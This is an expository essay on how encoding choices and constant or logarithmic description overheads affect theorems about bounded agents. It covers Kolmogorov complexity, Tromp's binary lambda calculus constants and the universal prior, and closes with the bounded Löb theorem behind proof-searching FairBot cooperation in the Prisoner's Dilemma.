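# How encoding choices and description overheads affect formal results about bounded agents

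## Description length and where its overheads come from

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached the idea independently in the mid-1960s. Researchers have since used it to describe ideal reasoners, such as a predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis, or an agent that plans using such a predictor. Related work in logic studies programs that search for proofs about each other.

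Theorems in both areas usually hold only "up to a constant" or "up to a logarithmic term". The constant comes from translating one programming language into another. The logarithm usually comes from writing down a number or marking where a string ends. Mathematicians drop both terms because the objects in their theorems can grow without limit, and the terms are negligible next to a long enough object. But real systems have a fixed size, and so do bounded agents, which have a finite limit on their program length, their running time or the length of the proofs they can search. For a bounded agent, the overhead is a definite number of bits or symbols, which may or may not be negligible.

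### Programs, machines and K(x)

In this theory, a program is a finite string of bits that a machine takes as input. The machine is a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. It either runs forever or halts with an output string. We can write each table of rules as a string, so we can list all Turing machines in order as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. A universal machine takes a number i and an input q and does whatever Tᵢ would do on q. A Python interpreter is an everyday example, since it takes the text of a program and does what that program specifies.

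We fix one universal machine as the reference machine. The description length of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes the reference machine output x. A program is self-delimiting if the machine can determine from the program alone where it ends, so no valid program is the beginning of another.

A string that repeats "01" a million times is two million bits long, yet its K is small, because a short loop prints it. Bédard (2025) points out in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that the first ten billion digits of π also have a short program. Their digit frequencies look random, so a code based on frequencies would save almost nothing. Most strings have no such program. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits and fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description that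 saves more than ten bits.

### The constant: translating between machines

The definition of K depends on the choice of reference machine. By the invariance theorem, however, for any two suitable reference machines U and V there is a constant c such that the values of K(x) measured on U and V differ by at most c bits for every string x.

To prove the bound, let q be the shortest program for x on V. U can simulate V, so there is an interpreter for V written for U. Adding that interpreter, in self-delimiting form, to the front of q gives a program for U. U reads the interpreter, then treats q as V would, and outputs x. This program is longer than q by the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. Swapping U and V gives the bound in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens,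 Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes a passage in which Solomonoff called the added prefix "translation instructions". Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, though he doubted that anyone could pick one of them without being arbitrary.

A universal machine is "suitable" only if it accepts the translated program at roughly its original length. Bédard describes a universal machine that fails this condition because it reads the program it simulates in unary, as a run of 1s. A 20-bit program then becomes a run of more than a million 1s. This machine can compute everything that any other can, but no constant bounds how much longer its programs must be than another machine's.

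The theorem does not fix which of two strings is simpler, even between suitable machines. Suppose x takes 3,000 bits on U and y takes 3,100, and the interpreters between U and another machine V take 400 bits. Then y may well have the shorter program on V. For any string x, one can also build a machine on which x takes only one bit. Let the program "1" print x, and let "0" followed by p do what U does on p. This machine is as legitimate as U. *Pushout Attachments and Conditional Complexity of Executable Models* (2026) concludes that the invariance constant does not make the choice of a model from finite data canonical, so any runnable selection procedure must first fix a machine or a code.

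Bauwens and colleagues sort theorems about complexity by whether they still hold when the complexity function changes by a bounded amount. Many do, such as the theorem that no program computes K or any function that stays within a constant of it. The truth of other statements depends on the universal machine. For plain complexity, which does not require programs to be self-delimiting, some universal machines give only even values and others only odd ones. An argument that needs the exact value of K, or a difference of a few bits, also depends on the machine.

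### The logarithm: marking ends and writing numbers

Suppose a machine has to read a 1,000-bit string followed by other data. A binary code has only two symbols, so it can't mark the end of the string with a blank, which would be a third. The code has to use extra bits to show where the string ends.

The simplest self-delimiting code records a string's length in unary. It writes one 0 for each bit of the string, then a 1, then the string. A 1,000-bit string therefore takes 1,000 + 1 + 1,000 = 2,001 bits, of which 1,001 are overhead.

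A better code writes the length in binary. The number 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary, ten digits long. The first digit of a binary number is always 1, so the code can leave it out and keep the nine digits 111101000. The reader still has to know that the length takes up nine digits, and here the code falls back on unary: nine 0s and a 1. The whole codeword is

000000000 1 111101000 followed by the 1,000 bits of the string.

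The reader counts nine 0s, skips the 1, and puts a 1 in front of the next nine digits to get 1,000 in binary, then reads that many more bits. Marking the length takes 9 + 1 + 9 = 19 bits, so the total is 1,019 bits. Encoding the number nine the same way, instead of writing nine 0s and a 1, saves three more bits.

| How the code marks the end | Bits spent on marking | Total for a 1,000-bit string |
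|---|---|---|
| Length in unary | 1,001 | 2,001 |
| Length in binary, its digit count in unary | 19 | 1,019 |
| One more layer of the same kind | 16 | 1,016 |

The second code gives the bound that appears throughout the literature, K(x) ≤ n + 2 log n + c for a string x of n bits. All logarithms here are to base 2. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) explains the middle term as information that helps the machine find the end of the description. Bédard has a sharper form, n + K(n) + O(1), where O(1) is a term that does not grow with the string. The sharper form matters when the length itself has a short description. A length of exactly 2^1000, for example, takes far fewer than 1,000 bits to specify, because it can be described as "two to the thousandth power".

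A cleverer code could not get rid of the logarithm, because of a counting rule called Kraft's inequality. Among all infinite sequences of coin flips, a fraction 2^(−L) begin with a given codeword of length L. If no codeword begins another, these fractions do not overlap, so they add up to at most 1 over the whole code. Suppose a code added only c extra bits to every string. The 2^n strings of length n would together take up a share of 2^n × 2^(−n−c) = 2^(−c). Every length would need this same share, and there are infinitely many lengths, so the total would exceed 1. The marking overhead therefore has to grow with n. Bédard sets as an exercise the more exact result that K(x) exceeds n + log n + log log n for infinitely many strings x.

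Plain complexity avoids this overhead for a single string, since a string of n bits never needs a program longer than n + O(1) bits, but the overhead returns when two programs are joined. Unless the programs are self-delimiting, the combined program must also encode where the first one ends, which adds an error of order log n to the rule for the complexity of a pair of strings. The corresponding rule for self-delimiting programs has an error of only O(1), because each program already encodes where it ends.

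In formal logic, the length of a numeral, the expression that names a number, also depends on the notation. Traditional arithmetic has a symbol 0 and a symbol S for "the next number after", so five is SSSSS0. In this unary notation, the numeral for one million takes 1,000,001 symbols. In binary it is 11110100001001000000, which takes 20. A system without digits can still have short numerals if it builds each number from its binary digits by repeated doubling and adding, as Pudlák (2016) does in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*. This takes about ten symbols per binary digit, or around two hundred for one million.

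Some proofs, including the standard one that no program computes K, require a number to be much larger than the number of bits needed to write it. If a program could compute K, a search program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose K is greater than some bound B. Suppose the fixed instructions take 1,000 bits and B is 1,100. Writing B in self-delimiting form takes 21 bits, so the search program is 1,021 bits long. Yet it prints a string that no program of 1,100 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If B were written in unary, it would take at least 1,100 bits by itself, so the search program would be longer than 1,100 bits and there would be no contradiction.

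### The universal prior

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, used program length to define a prior, which is the weight a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. This universal prior gives each computable hypothesis h a weight of about 2^(−K(h)), so each extra bit of description halves the weight. Ten extra bits divide it by 1,024, and a hundred by about 10^30. To end up with the same weight as a shorter hypothesis, the longer one has to assign the observed data a probability that is higher by the same factor.

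Self-delimiting programs are essential here too. If the reference machine is fed coin flips, the chance that it reads a particular program p is 2 to the power of minus the length of p. By Kraft's inequality, the chances for all halting programs add up to at most 1, as probabilities should. Bédard shows that with plain programs, the sum over just the programs that print a single string is already infinite, because some machine prints that string on every input.

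A second way to weigh a string x is to add up the chances that the coin flips produce each program that outputs it, instead of counting only the shortest program. The coding theorem shows that the two weights agree up to a constant factor for strings, but this may not hold for hypotheses. According to *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, a change of machine can change the total weight of all the programs that define the same probabilistic hypothesis by more than any constant factor. Predictions from the two weightings still agree up to a constant factor.

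*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that a constant number of bits in K is a constant factor in the prior. That factor can be very large. An interpreter of 100 bits, which is short by the standards of software, allows the relative weight of two hypotheses to shift by a factor of 2^100 or more. Encoding length also appears as an exponent in the theory's main guarantee. In the form given in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), the universal mixture assigns any sequence at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that a given machine assigns it, where ℓ is the length of that machine's encoding. The guarantee covers every computable predictor, but it is weaker for those that take more bits to encode on the reference machine.

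### Proofs as strings of symbols

Agents that reason about each other by proof also need a way to represent formulas and proofs as numbers, because they use formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, whose statements are all about numbers. Kurt Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. In the version that Pudlák uses, formulas and proofs are strings of bits, and the Gödel number of a string is the number you get by putting a 1 in front of it and reading the result in binary.

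The choice of numeral matters because a proof 1,000 bits long has a Gödel number of at least 2^1000. A unary numeral for that number would need more than 10^301 symbols, which no physical system could store, so a bounded agent using unary numerals could never write down a reference to a specific proof of any interesting length. The length of a binary numeral is roughly proportional to the length of the proof.

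Proof length also needs a definition. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) measures it in characters rather than lines, because a single line can be too long for any computer to store. The paper requires a proof system that can write any number k in about log k symbols and can introduce abbreviations, so that a proof has to write out a long numeral only once.

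With these choices made, the system can express the claim that φ has a proof, in the system itself, of at most k symbols. Critch writes this as □ₖφ. The number k is the proof budget, the greatest number of symbols allowed in a proof that an agent searches for. The claim contains a fixed formula that defines what a proof is, a numeral for the Gödel number of φ, and a numeral for k. If k is one million, its numeral takes 20 symbols in binary and 1,000,001 in unary. In unary, the claim is therefore longer than the budget, so an agent with that budget could never prove it.

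The same holds for the finite consistency statement Con(n), which asserts that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. With binary numerals, the statement's length grows like log n. A proof has to contain the sentence it proves, so it is at least as long as that sentence. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) observes that binary numerals make this trivial lower bound logarithmic instead of linear. Determining how far the shortest proof exceeds this bound is much harder.

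Researchers who drop the overheads rarely have to defend the choice, and they are often right to drop them. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about the condition for doing so. It measures how much new structure appears when parts combine into a whole, and it leaves out all constant and logarithmic terms, on the assumption that the differences of interest are large enough for coding overheads not to change the comparison. That assumption can hold for one use of a number and fail for another. The 19 bits that mark the end of a 1,000-bit string add less than 2% to its length, but a 19-bit difference between two hypotheses under the universal prior means odds of 524,288 to 1. A claim that an overhead is small should therefore specify what it is small compared with.

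## How large the constant is on actual machines

In 1965, when nobody had measured the constant for a real pair of machines, Kolmogorov guessed that it would be hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes the passage. Kolmogorov argued that if the machines differ by a few hundred bits, the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is in effect a single number. That inference is fair for a text of about three million characters, whose shortest description very probably runs to more than a million bits. Programmers have since written enough interpreters to check whether machines really differ by so little.

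### Binary lambda calculus

Measuring the constant requires a reference machine simple enough to write down in full. *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes one that Tromp designed in 2004. It is based on the lambda calculus, a notation from the late 1920s in which everything is a function and the only operation is applying one function to another.

Tromp encodes a lambda term as a self-delimiting string of bits, using three rules. A function definition is 00 followed by the code of the function's body. The application of one function to another is 01 followed by the codes of both. A variable is a run of 1s followed by a 0, where the number of 1s shows which enclosing function the variable belongs to, counting outwards from the innermost. The identity function, which returns whatever it receives, is 00 10, or four bits. The function that takes x, y and z and applies z to x and then to y is 00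 00 00 01 01 10 1110 110, or 19 bits.

A full program is a term followed by any sequence of bits. The machine decodes the term and passes it the remaining bits as a list. The end of the list determines which kind of complexity the machine measures. If the list ends with a recognisable marker, the program can detect the end of its input, and the length of the shortest program is the plain complexity. Tromp can instead end the list with a term whose evaluation never finishes. A program that reads too far then never finishes either, so it must determine where to stop without an end marker, and the length of the shortest program is K.

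The universal machine is a lambda term encoded in 232 bits. Justine (2022) describes a virtual machine for the language that can implement itself in 170 bits. Turing machines need much longer encodings. According to *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006), a universal one that Roger Penrose worked out in *The Emperor's New Mind* takes 5,495 bits.

With the machine fixed, theorems that usually end in O(1) get actual numbers. Tromp proves each of these bounds by exhibiting a program:

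| What the program describes | Upper bound in bits |
|---|---|
| A string of n bits (plain complexity) | n + 4 |
| A string of n bits written twice (plain complexity) | n + 66 |
| A string x (K) | length of x in a self-delimiting code + 338 |
| A pair of strings x and y (K) | K(x) + K(y, given the shortest program for x) + 657 |
| The infinite sequence that marks which numbers are prime (plain complexity) | 167 |

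The 4 in the first row is the length in bits of the identity function, which copies its input to the output. The third row can be applied to the previous section's 1,000-bit string, which needed 19 bits to mark its end. Tromp's self-delimiting code also adds 19 bits for nearly all strings of that length, so the bound on K is 1,000 + 19 + 338 = 1,357 bits. Theorists usually write out the logarithmic overhead, here 19 bits, and hide the 338-bit constant in O(1). The end-marking would reach 338 bits only for a string about 10^96 bits long. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so the constant in this bound is larger than the logarithmic overhead for any string that could exist.

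A shorter program would lower any of these figures. Tromp's 2006 figure for the third row was 413, compared with 338 now, and his figure for the fourth was 2,288, compared with 657 now. Chaitin's LISP program for the fourth took 2,872 bits. Tromp also changed the convention for what counts as a self-delimiting program between the two versions, so the figures depend on that convention as well as on the language and the programmer's skill.

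### From one language to another

Tromp worked out the constant in the invariance theorem for the lambda calculus and combinatory logic. Combinatory logic builds every function from two fixed ones, which Tromp encodes as 00 and 01, with a 1 for each application. Moving from combinators to lambda terms adds at most 130 bits to the description of any string. Moving the other way adds at most 617 bits, a bound Tromp states without proof.

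Tromp also gives an interpreter for Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight instructions that works much like a Turing machine. The interpreter takes 829 bits in a byte-based version of binary lambda calculus. He leaves writing an interpreter for binary lambda calculus in Brainfuck as an exercise for "die-hard Brainfuck programmers", so he gives no value for the constant in that direction.

The figure of 829 depends on how one measures a Brainfuck program. Brainfuck has eight instructions, so each needs only three bits, but the interpreter reads each one as an eight-bit character. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff compare languages with different alphabets by multiplying the number of symbols by the logarithm of the alphabet's size. By that rule, a program of 10,000 instructions has 30,000 bits, but the interpreter reads 80,000. The gap grows with the length of the program, so no constant bounds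 it. An interpreter for the three-bit form would make the overhead constant again, but it would need extra code to unpack the instructions.

For languages that people use at work, the constants run to thousands of bits. According to a page of the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs, the lambda machine written in C takes 650 bytes, or about 4,300 bits if each byte is one of the 95 printable characters. Justine's interpreter takes 383 bytes, or 3,064 bits, which is small enough to attach to a compressed file so that the file can unpack itself. Tromp (2026) notes in *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* that even the empty program "main(){}" takes 64 bits in C.

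Kolmogorov's estimate of hundreds of bits is therefore about right for languages designed to be tiny, but about ten times too low for C. All these figures are the lengths of existing interpreters, so the true constants may be lower.

A harder test is to describe the same object separately in two languages. Tromp does this for some extremely large numbers, comparing the shortest known lambda terms that reach them with the smallest known Turing machines that do:

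| Milestone to pass | Lambda term, bits | Turing machine, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Graham's number | 49 | 168 |
| Growth rate of Goodstein's function | 111 | 816 |
| Limit of the Bashicu matrix system | 331 | 3,000 |
| Loader's number | 1,850 | 24,360 |

The last gap, of 22,510 bits, is in the range that Kolmogorov thought reasonable machines would avoid. Tromp blames the difficulty of programming Turing machines. The Turing machine for Loader's number has 1,015 states, and its builders resorted to including a lambda calculus interpreter. The encoding is also wasteful. It lists what the machine does in each numbered state, and about 8,700 of the 24,360 bits record only the arbitrary order of the states. This waste grows with the number of states, so a bare state table is not a suitable reference machine in the sense of the invariance theorem, and the table above does not measure the constant.

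### Where a small machine hides its size

A machine with a short self-interpreter is not necessarily simple, because the machine's definition can include much of the interpreter, and description length does not count that definition. *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT*, by Stay, gives an example. Stay wanted small machines with self-delimiting programs, about which one could prove theorems with whole numbers in place of O(1), and knew of only two earlier examples, both by Chaitin. One of Stay's designs, Keraia, has a universal program of six bits, 111000, compared with 232 for Tromp's. The six bits only have to call the function that interprets programs, because in Keraia the single bit 0 already stands for that function.

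Stay also shows that a very simple language can have an overhead that isn't constant. Chris Barker's Iota has one built-in function, written 0, and one operation, application, written 1. Every program has to form a complete tree of applications, which rules out most bit strings. Two extra bits allow slightly less than four times as many programs, and the shortfall accumulates. For some strings of a million bits, a program consisting only of such a tree must be about 30 bits longer than the string, and for longer strings the excess grows like one and a half times the logarithm of the length. Iota can compute anything, but it lacks the constant bound on overhead that a suitable machine would have. Letting raw data follow the program, as Tromp did, fixes the problem. Stay does this for Keraia by treating the first complete tree as the program and everything after it as input.

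### Ranking short strings by brute force

A constant of several hundred bits can hide any difference in complexity between strings of ten or twenty bits. Jean-Paul Delahaye, Hector Zenil and colleagues have tried to avoid this problem by running very large numbers of small machines and counting how often each string is output. By the coding theorem, a string that random programs produce often must have a short program. If a fraction D of the outputs are the string s, the method estimates the complexity of s as −log D.

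Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, compared all 4,096 two-state, two-symbol Turing machines with the 256 elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each update to 0 or 1 based on their own value and their two neighbours' values. They ran every machine once on a background of 0s and once on a background of 1s, for 10n steps when studying strings of length n. Among three-bit strings, the Turing machines produced 000 with a frequency of 0.436 and 001 with a frequency of 0.003. If complexity is the negative base-2 logarithm of frequency, these strings would have complexities of 1.2 and 8.4 bits.

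Next they merged each string with its mirror image and with the version that swaps 0s and 1s, ranked the results by frequency, and checked whether the two kinds of machine gave the same order. The rank correlation (1 means identical orders, 0 means no relation) was 1 for strings of two and three bits, fell to 0.44 at six bits, and was back up to 0.80 at twelve.

The two systems are quite different and do agree, but only over a narrow range. Twelve-bit strings fall into 1,056 groups after the merging, and the comparison at that length ranked only 11 of them. No two-state, two-symbol Turing machine is universal, but the coding theorem is about universal machines, and it holds only up to a constant that could be many times larger than twelve bits. The frequencies are a reasonable measure of how easily small machines produce a string. Treating them as a measure of K requires assuming that larger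 machines would keep the same order. Delahaye and Zenil state this assumption as a conjecture that the rankings from both kinds of machine converge to one limit. They would then call a machine natural if it preserves the limiting order. This test depends on which systems are used to find the limit, and those were picked because they looked natural.

Later tables go up to five states, where there are about 27 trillion machines. Identifying the ones that never halt requires knowing the longest time that a halting five-state machine can run. This fifth "busy beaver" number is 47,176,870 steps, which Quanta Magazine (2025) reports was settled in 2024 by a largely amateur online team. A full table for six states is out of reach because there are about 95 quadrillion machines and, as Tromp points out, whether some of them halt depends on very hard mathematical problems.

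For larger objects, the researchers use the block decomposition method. They cut the object into small blocks, look up each distinct block in the table, and add the logarithm of the number of times it occurs. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation Using a Reusable Code-Based Block* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that can also describe one block, or the program for it, with the help of another. This saves bits when blocks share a mechanism, for example when one is the other with its rows and columns swapped.

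The new method of Sakabe and colleagues relies on programs that generate the blocks, and the estimated complexity of such a program may not match the estimate for its block. They call the sum of these mismatches the representation overhead. The new estimate is guaranteed to be lower than the old one only if the savings from reuse exceed this overhead, and they suggest a further safety margin for each reuse to cover recording which block serves as the source. Since a fixed block size allows only finitely many blocks, the representation overhead is O(1), but they warn that the constant "may be large". There are 65,536 possible blocks of four by four binary cells, so the 62,500 blocks in a black-and-white picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels could all differ. If they do, and each mismatch is a single bit, the overhead is 62,500 bits on a picture of a million bits. Sakabe and colleagues list this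 overhead among the method's limitations. They offer a plan for an implementation but have not tested one, and it remains open how often the savings would exceed the overhead on real data.

### No bound covers every machine

The constants so far come from machines that people built in good faith, but the theory also allows machines designed to make the constant large. Suppose x is a random string of a billion bits, and V is the machine from the previous section on which x has a one-bit program. On U, x has a complexity of about a billion bits, so the constant between U and V is at least about a billion bits. A longer x makes the constant larger, so no bound can hold for all pairs of universal machines.

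V can simulate U with one extra bit, the 0 in front of each program, but U can simulate V only with a program that contains x. Delahaye and Zenil, following the philosopher Kevin Kelly, describe the complexity of x as "buried" inside V. Machines like V can be built to make a particular agent fail, as a later section discusses.

Most people would call V a cheat. Tromp discusses the same trick in the search for the largest number that fits in 64 bits, where anyone can invent a language whose one-bit program evaluates to the current record plus one. He thinks the line between cheating and not cheating "cannot be formalized, only recognized after the fact", though others have tried to formalise it.

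One proposal is to accept a family of machines if each can imitate the others with a short program. The lambda and combinator machines pass, with 130 and 617 bits, and V fails because U needs a billion-bit program to imitate it. But short translations only show that the machines resemble each other. If we alter every machine in the family so that it swaps two outputs, a string of a million 0s and a random string of the same length, every translation program still works unchanged. The altered family passes the test as well as the original, yet on all its machines the random string is simple and the string of 0s is complex.

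In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried a more ambitious version, using a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine receives random bits until they form a program for imitating another machine, and the walk moves to that machine. The walk would often visit machines that others can imitate with short programs, and would rarely visit one like V, which takes a billion exact bits to reach. If each machine's share of the visits settled down in the long run, the shares would give a ranking of machines, and from it a measure of complexity, without anyone having to choose a machine first.

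Müller proved that no such settled distribution exists over the set of all machines. The swapping trick exchanges outputs in every machine at once, which leaves the chances of moving between machines unchanged, so a machine and its altered copy would need equal shares. Any machine has infinitely many altered copies, one for each way to rearrange the outputs, and infinitely many equal positive shares cannot add up to 1. Some restricted sets of machines do have a settled distribution, but the result then depends on the choice of set, as it previously depended on the choice of machine. Müller suspects that every other attempt to remove the constant will fail too.

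A more modest safeguard is to use a machine that was defined before the question arose. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends Turing machines on this ground, because the model is so old and fixed that nobody can have adjusted it to get a wanted result. Tromp replies that the lambda calculus is slightly older and leaves fewer details to choose than Turing machines, which need a tape alphabet size and a halting rule. Using an old machine guards against deliberate tailoring, but it doesn't show that the machine is the right one, and these two candidates still differ in the number of bits they assign.

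### A 500-bit constant at three sizes

Suppose that each of two machines can simulate the other by adding 500 bits to a program, which is typical of the smaller figures above. The complexity of a single object can change by up to 500 bits from one machine to the other. The difference in complexity between two objects can change by up to 1,000 bits, because one object's shortest description may get 500 bits longer while the other's gets 500 bits shorter.

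| Length of each object | 500 bits as a share of it | 1,000 bits as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 500% | 1,000% |
| 10,000 bits | 5% | 10% |
| One billion bits | 0.00005% | 0.0001% |

For 100-bit strings, the theorem gives no useful guarantee. A string that looks random on one machine may be among the simplest on the other. For 10,000-bit strings, whether the ranking holds depends on the gap between their complexities. If one string compresses to 4,000 bits and another to 9,800, the first is simpler on both machines, but if the second compresses to 4,600, the order may reverse. For billion-bit strings, the order can reverse only if the two complexities agree to within one part in a million, and for most purposes such strings count as equally complex.

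When the objects are hypotheses under the universal prior, only the difference in bits matters, so the percentages don't help. Offsetting a shift of 1,000 bits takes a thousand observations that are each twice as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. A reasoner with only fifty such observations could still reach opposite conclusions on the two machines.

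## Cooperation between programs that search for bounded proofs

In a game between programs that search for proofs, an overhead can change how a program acts, rather than just shifting a number as it does in a complexity measurement. A program whose budget is one symbol too small for a proof acts exactly as it would if no proof existed. Researchers have worked this out most fully for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

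In that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players who meet only once therefore both defect, and each gets 1 point instead of 3.

This reasoning assumes that one player's choice can't depend on the other's. The assumption fails if the players are programs and each receives the other's source code before it chooses. A program could then be written to cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. Two copies would cooperate, and neither programmer could do better by submitting a different program. But the program would defect against a cooperative opponent whose code differed from its own by a single space.

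### FairBot and its budget

FairBot's choice depends on how the opponent acts, however the opponent's code is written. With a proof budget of k, FairBot checks every string of at most k symbols for a valid proof, in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

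Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compare it with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. In one of their warm-up exercises, a CUPOD limited to proofs of at most ten characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof that the program defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

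FairBot's behavior against a copy of itself is harder to work out. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the copy cooperates, which depends on the copy finding a proof that FairBot cooperates, and so on. A proof that followed this chain would never end, so it could not fit into any budget. If there were no other proof to find, both programs would defect. When Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% predicted that the search would run out of budget and the programs would defect.

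That prediction is wrong for large budgets. The code is consistent with either outcome. If a short enough proof of cooperation exists, both programs find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion is true. Otherwise, both defect. Such a proof need not follow the chain.

### Löb's theorem and its bounded version

The logician Martin Löb proved the key result in 1955. Let φ be any sentence of arithmetic, and let □φ be the sentence "φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic". Löb's theorem is that if Peano arithmetic proves "if □φ, then φ", it also proves φ. The system can therefore prove "if □φ, then φ" only for sentences that it can prove anyway, even though the implication means only that φ is true if the system proves it. When φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

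Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, applies Löb's theorem to two FairBots with no limit on proof length. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". From the programs' code, Peano arithmetic can prove that if a proof of φ exists, each FairBot eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates. Since Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "if □φ, then φ", Löb's theorem implies that it can also prove φ, and both programs cooperate.

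A program with no limit on its search may run forever, so this argument does not cover programs that are guaranteed to finish. Critch (2016) proved a version for programs with limited searches. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a blog post announcing the result, concludes that infinite computing resources did not cause the strange behaviour of such agents.

The bounded theorem uses a sentence p[k] about a number k, a budget f(k) that is an increasing computable function, and the proof expansion function e. If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove in at most e(n) symbols that such a proof exists.

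Suppose the system proves, for all k at once, that if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p[k] is true. Suppose also that, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds e(c log k). Then the system proves p[k] for every k above some threshold.

For FairBot, p[k] is "FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy", and f(k) is k. The code guarantees that FairBot cooperates with its copy if p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols. If expansion multiplies the length of a proof by a constant, the growth condition requires only that k eventually exceed every multiple of log k, which it does, so FairBot cooperates with its copy once k is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, derive the same outcome for a fully specified proof system and have checked their work in the proof assistant Lean.

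Two copies of CUPOD meet the same condition with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so with large budgets they defect against each other. Two copies of FairBot cooperate, even though CUPOD seems more generous because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

The words "whatever constant c one picks" are essential. Critch and colleagues restate the theorem for linear expansion but require only that f(k) exceed c log k for some positive c. A budget of one thousandth of log k would then qualify, although it is too small to hold the numeral for k. If a false sentence about k contains this numeral, the system can prove that no proof of the sentence fits the budget. It can therefore prove that the sentence is true if it has a proof that short, and the theorem would imply that the false sentence is provable. The agents in their paper have budgets proportional to k, which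 also satisfy the strict condition, so the slip doesn't affect their results.

### The proof, symbol by symbol

Critch's proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem and keeps count of the symbols. For FairBot it runs as follows.

1. Construct a sentence ψ[k] that refers to itself: "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p[k]". The inner budget g(k) is smaller than k, and the last two steps determine how large it has to be. Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences supplies ψ[k]. It also supplies a proof, valid for all k at once, that ψ[k] is equivalent to the claim it makes.

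2. Apply this general proof to one particular k. The general proof has a fixed length, but the specialised one has to contain the numeral for k, which adds a multiple of log k symbols. This is the logarithmic overhead.

3. Working inside the system, suppose that ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Combine this proof with the result of step 2. The combination proves the claim that ψ[k] makes, namely "if ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p[k]". Combining two proofs adds a constant number of symbols, for the inference from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B".

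4. To reach p[k] itself, the system also needs a proof that ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. It can get one by writing out the supposed proof and checking it line by line. This takes up to e(g(k)) symbols, which is the expansion.

5. Put the pieces together. They give a proof of p[k] whose length is g(k) + e(g(k)), plus a multiple of log k, plus a constant. If the total is at most k, FairBot finds a proof and cooperates, so p[k] is true. The system has now shown, for all large k, that if ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p[k]. That is ψ[k] itself, so the system has proved ψ[k].

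6. All of this amounts to one proof of some fixed length, say N symbols, that covers every large k. Specialising it to a particular k again adds a multiple of log k. If the result is no longer than g(k), then ψ[k] has a proof short enough to meet its own condition, and p[k] follows.

The inner budget must be at least N plus a multiple of log k for step 6 to work, and after expansion it must still fit into k for step 5 to work. A suitable g exists if k outgrows the expansion of every multiple of log k, which is where the theorem's condition comes from. The system never has to prove that a search has failed. Duclaux and colleagues note that such a proof can take more symbols than the search allows.

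As an example with invented figures, suppose that N is one million symbols, that specialising a proof adds 100 symbols for each binary digit of k, and that expansion multiplies a proof's length by 1,000. For k near one billion, log k is about 30, so specialising adds 3,000 symbols and the inner budget must be at least 1,003,000. Expansion raises this to 1,003,000,000, and adding the inner budget brings the total to about 1,004,000,000. The argument therefore guarantees cooperation once FairBot's budget passes roughly one billion symbols.

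The logarithmic overhead accounts for only about 0.3% of this total. Doubling N or the expansion factor would nearly double the threshold, while doubling the overhead per digit would barely change it. The constant also matters far more than the logarithm on Tromp's machine.

### What keeps the overheads small

Critch and colleagues require a formal system that has short numerals and abbreviations and can express every computable function. They also assume that, for some constant e*, the system can check any proof of n symbols within e* × n symbols. They defend this assumption by arguing that a computer can check proofs in realistic formal systems in time proportional to their length.

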